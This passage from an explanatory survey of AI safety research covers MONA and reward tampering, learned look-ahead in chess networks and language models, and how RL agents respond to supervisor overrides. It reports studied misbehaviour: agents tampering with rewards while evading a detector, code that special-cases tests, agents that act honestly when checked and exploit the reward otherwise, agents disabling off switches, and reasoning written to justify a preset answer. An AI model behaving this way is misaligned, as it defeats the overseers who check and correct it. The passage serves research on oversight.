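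Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by moving the blocks. The table shows results for agents trained with policy gradients, except for the ordinary agents, which used a form of Q-learning.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
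| Ordinary, feedback stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Short-sighted, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Short-sighted, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, true rewards that it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% measures accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval matched that rate. Short-sighted training alone prevented most of the tampering. The agent without decoupling tampered when its route to the apples passed near a block, but it didn't make detours to do so. Decoupling prevented most of these remaining cases. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

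These results depend on accurate approval, which came from a network trained on the true rewards, and they average only two training runs. The theory also requires tampering to affect all ratings equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails if an action can specifically raise its own rating, as a persuasive message might. Decoupling can also make the overseer's job harder, because they have to judge actions whose effects nobody will see.

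### What MONA gives up

MONA does nothing to prevent single-step exploits. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty, not MONA, discouraged this because such code is long.

This kind of training can also prevent a system from learning good strategies that overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. Filan doubts that this is the best example, because strong players found the move plausible once they saw it. But Filan thinks some openings that computers have discovered would be hard to approve without looking about ten moves ahead, and suggests training a Go program on the judgments of a good amateur to measure how far it can surpass its overseer.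 Lindner expects a system trained with MONA to become much better than its overseers at tasks such as research, because people can recognize good proposals that they couldn't have written.

Farquhar and colleagues recommended trying better monitoring before MONA for the systems of early 2025, because serious reward hacking was rare and the stakes were fairly low. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Multi-step training has since become a large part of building language models, which weakens the case for waiting.

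Lindner points out that ordinary chatbot training is already close to MONA because it optimizes one reply at a time for human approval. The difference between MONA and ordinary training matters for agents that work for hours, where a designer could rate an agent's approach after an hour instead of its final result after a day. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo.

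### Evidence from larger language-model training

Farquhar and colleagues wanted more realistic tests but found it hard to get multi-step reinforcement learning to work on the language models they had. They abandoned one experiment in which ordinary training was supposed to teach two bidders to collude in a series of auctions. The bidders tried collusion but never settled on it, so there was no exploit for MONA to prevent. The core team has since moved on to other work.

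*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) bears on the method indirectly. It trained a language model on whole conversations with a simulated user, using the average of a reward model's scores for each reply.

 

The model's performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, rose and then fell while the learned score kept rising, much as it did when the researchers trained on single replies. Some of the exploits were the same, such as stacking several questions in one reply. Exploits like these raise the learned score within a single step, so MONA would not remove them.

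Longer tasks may produce more of the exploits that MONA targets. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that agents will exploit rewards through a series of intermediate actions and leaves the question to future work.

Designers can also weaken the link between later rewards and earlier actions without removing it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes research that identified summing step scores as a primary cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Valuing a step by the lowest score that follows, instead of the sum, substantially reduced the problem. If the steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, padding it with more high-scoring steps raises the sum above 2.0 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. Unlike MONA, this method still passes credit back to earlier steps,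 so a model can learn to prepare an exploit as long as every step scores well.

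## How predictable planners and greedy policies are

An overseer who could predict a system's behaviour would have less need of a method like MONA. But prediction can mean forecasting the system's next few actions, knowing what it aims at, or knowing how it will respond when its situation changes, and an overseer may be able to do one of these without the others. Most people know that a chess engine aims to win, but few can guess its next move. A commuter who takes the same train every day is easy to forecast, but that routine doesn't show what the commuter will do if the line closes.

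### Reading the objective and the plan

A run-time planner has separate parts for scoring outcomes, modeling the world and searching for plans. A designer can check how it would score any outcome, inspect the plan before the system acts, forbid certain actions, or change the score without retraining. Yann LeCun made this separation central to a 2022 proposal for machine intelligence. In it, a cost module scores the states that a world model predicts, and the system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. LeCun later called such systems objective-driven and suggested adding guardrail costs, which limit the system's choice of plans on every task. The 2022 proposal also includes a reactive mode, in which a policy trained on the planner's choices acts without searching.

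A designer who can read the objective still may not be able to predict the best plan. The rules of chess state the goal exactly, but players still have to find the winning move. A score learned from preferences is also computed by a large network, which a designer can query but can't read like a rule. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, anyone could have used the reward model to score an arm in the corner of the workspace, but nobody had a reason to until the planner moved the arm there. A guardrail learned from labels can contain the same kind of error. A hand-written limit on something measurable, such as a robot's grip force, avoids that problem if the world model predicts the force correctly.

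Seeing an agent's plan helps with forecasting its actions. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared four agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. MuZero and Thinker plan with a learned world model. DRC has no world model but runs several rounds of computation before each move and behaves as if it plans. IMPALA is an ordinary reinforcement learner that shows no sign of planning. For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network on up to 50,000 recorded steps to predict the next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

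Given only the current state and action, the predictor was right about MuZero 40% of the time. Adding the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most raised this to 87%. If mistakes on different steps were independent, these figures would correspond to 83% and 97% per action. Thinker's plans helped about as much, while the internal activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately. MuZero may still depart from its plan, because it searches again at every step.

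Another way to forecast agents without an explicit search is to run a copy of the policy in a simulator. With an accurate world model, this predicted DRC and IMPALA even better than reading the plans predicted MuZero and Thinker. Chung and colleagues then made the world model worse by shrinking it, by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions, or by blurring the agent's position. Action forecasts based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. A planner can still choose sensibly when its model gets details wrong, but a copied policy may behave strangely in a simulated state unlike any it saw in training.

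The predictors also had to predict whether the agent would step on a blue square that had no effect on the reward. The activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help, probably because those agents had learned to ignore the square. The planners' plans helped because their world model had learned to predict the whole board. This difference matters if a learned reward omits something people care about. But with the worse world models, neither approach was consistently better at predicting this event.

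### Staying close to human behaviour

People can also predict a system's behavior if it acts as a person would. Maia, a family of chess networks that McIlroy-Young and colleagues released in 2020, learned to predict the moves of ordinary online players, with a separate network for each skill level. The networks predicted about half of players' moves, more than conventional engines did, and each was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on.

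A network that imitates people without looking ahead plays less well, because it sometimes blunders where a careful player would not. In 2022, Jacob and colleagues combined imitation with search and penalized the search for departing from the imitated policy. The resulting policy follows the same reweighting formula as the KL-penalized objective. The imitated human policy is the reference policy, the search's value for each action is the score, and λ, the weight on the penalty, takes the place of β.

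Suppose people choose a natural move 60% of the time and a better one 5% of the time, and the better move wins 10 percentage points more often. With λ = 0.1, the odds in favour of the natural move fall from 12 to 1 to about 4 to 1. With λ = 0.02, the odds are about 12 to 1 in favour of the better move.

In chess and Go, this kind of search played better than imitation alone and predicted strong humans' moves more accurately. Strong players look ahead too, so a model of them is more realistic if it also looks ahead somewhat. In the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, the method predicted human moves as well as imitation did and played substantially better. A later system, Diplodocus, added reinforcement learning with the same kind of penalty. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of it ranked first and third.

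Planning and human-like behaviour are therefore compatible if the penalty is strong enough. But even a good model of people fails to predict a large share of individual moves. The accuracy figures also come from positions that people reached in their own games, so they are weaker evidence of what a system would do in situations that no person has faced. An imitator also inherits the mixture of goals and habits that produced the demonstrations, which may be familiar but which nobody has written down.

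### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Critics of myopic training argued that a system with no planner, or with a short training horizon, may still look ahead internally. Researchers have since tested this by examining networks as they select actions.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero with search switched off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has a single best line, which starts with the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move.

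To test what the network relied on, they ran it on a puzzle and on a nearly identical board, for instance one with a piece removed. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered board into the run on the original. If this changes the preferred move, the network relied on those activations. Copying them for the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The altered square and the square where the first move lands also matter, for obvious reasons. Among the other squares, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

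One component of the network often carried information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million, had an effect equivalent to lowering a probability from 50% to 18% or less. A simple classifier could also identify the landing square of the second move from the network's activations 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the activations came from a copy of the network with random weights.

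These puzzles are unusually hard, so the result doesn't show that the network looks ahead in every position. Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network does compare them and that it processes positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varied greatly between positions.

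Knowing that a network has worked out a plan isn't enough to predict its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move the same network would have made at each of its layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the move read from a middle layer was the solution, but the final output was a different move. Signs of look-ahead were still present, and in 97% of these puzzles the network's value estimate favoured the position after the correct move. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quieter move.

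Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A monitor that read only the middle layers would have predicted the wrong move.

### A planner that nobody built

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* studies a DRC agent that plays Sokoban. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step there or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, their outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the agent sometimes dropped a blocked route. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes predicted its later moves better.

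They tested causation on two kinds of level, 200 of each, in which the agent could take a short or a long route and normally took the short one. They altered the activations so that the agent represented the short route as unused and the long one as the route to take. The table shows how often the agent then completed the level by the long route, across the network's three layers.

| Intervention | Using the classifiers' directions | Using random directions |
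|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the agent itself | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Redirecting a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The routes therefore influence the agent's behaviour. They emerged during training at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time to compute. An agent of this type only moderately helped Chung and colleagues' general-purpose predictor, which suggests that an internal plan can be real but much harder to use than an explicit search. To find this agent's plan, the researchers had to guess in advance which features of the board it would plan with. The agent's repeated rounds of computation also suit planning, so it is unclear whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

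### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model samples one token at a time without searching, but it can prepare for a later word. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit", and internal features representing that word were already active at the line break before it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they injected the features of an unrelated word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

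Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide such planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word later. In backward planning, it also changes the words in between so that they lead up to that word. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. They found features for the planned word in Qwen-3, a family of open models. Suppressing these features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and strengthening them corrected many cases where a model had wrongly preferred "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest of the five they examined this way, chose "an" reliably.

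Couplets were harder for the models. When the rhyme features at the end of the first line were changed, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the altered second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line did. Hanna and Ameisen therefore found forward planning but little backward planning.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Shifting the activations at one position near the end of the first line towards a different rhyme changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They also removed the last word from second lines the models had written normally, and had the models complete them without seeing the first line. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance. Without the first line, only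 the wording of the second could lead a model back to the rhyme, so this test may detect weaker backward planning than Hanna and Ameisen's could.

A plan may also be readable at a position where the model doesn't use it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the activations there with those from a poem with another rhyme. This produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in any other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, because those models kept relying on the rhyming word at the end of the first line. A monitor at the line break would therefore have found the rhyme in all three of the largest models, even though editing the activations there changed the rhyme in only one.

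These plans cover a line of verse at most. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding text, even if its earlier predictions were wrong, whereas a model that learns from its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes. None of these studies tested that idea, which is most relevant to the agents now trained on long tasks.

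A model's written reasoning is a less dependable guide to its choices than MuZero's visible plan. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models wrote reasoning that justified it. The models had apparently settled on the answer before writing the argument. MuZero's search record, by contrast, is part of the computation that selects the move.

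### How agents respond when someone overrides them

An overseer may also need to know how a system will respond when people interfere with it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose chosen action isn't always the one carried out, for example because a supervisor steps in. They show that an agent's response depends on the equation its training algorithm solves.

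The difference lies in how an algorithm values the state that an action leads to:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there, whether or not the supervisor would allow it.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the value of the action that the policy would choose there.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually takes place, including any override.
- Evolution strategies assign no values to states. They try many policies and favour those that earn the most reward overall.

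In one experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

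With no discount, Q-learning values the simulation at 1 and reality at 3, which is the reward for a successful exploit. It therefore chooses reality, and the supervisor stops it. Empirical Sarsa counts the abort and values reality at −3, so it chooses the simulation. The table shows what Langlois and Everitt found in all 100 training runs of each algorithm. The last column gives the reward when the agent gets the task it chose, which happened 90% of the time.

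| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves honestly | Exploits | 3 |

Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaves well when it is checked and exploits the flaw in the reward when it isn't. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the low-scoring agents may be preferable, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

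Ignoring interference is sometimes undesirable. In another test, an agent could disable an off switch that a supervisor might use to stop it. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two kinds disabled it. But when agents could drink whisky that made their later actions partly random, the Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents drank it and the others avoided it. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by treating the whisky's effects as part of the environment and the supervisor's interference as an override.

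None of these agents searches when it acts, so we can't tell how a system will respond to an override just from knowing that it has no planner at run time. Planners should also differ in how they respond, depending on their world model. If the model predicts that a supervisor will step in, a search for high reward will favour plans that avoid this. If the model assumes that every action goes through, avoiding intervention doesn't increase the predicted reward.

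The experiments used tiny environments, and the guarantee for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. The experiments also left out policy-gradient methods such as PPO. These methods respond to the reward the agent actually receives, so in this respect they resemble evolution strategies more than Q-learning. A language model trained with them could therefore learn to avoid intervention if its training includes episodes in which a supervisor intervened and the agent lost reward.
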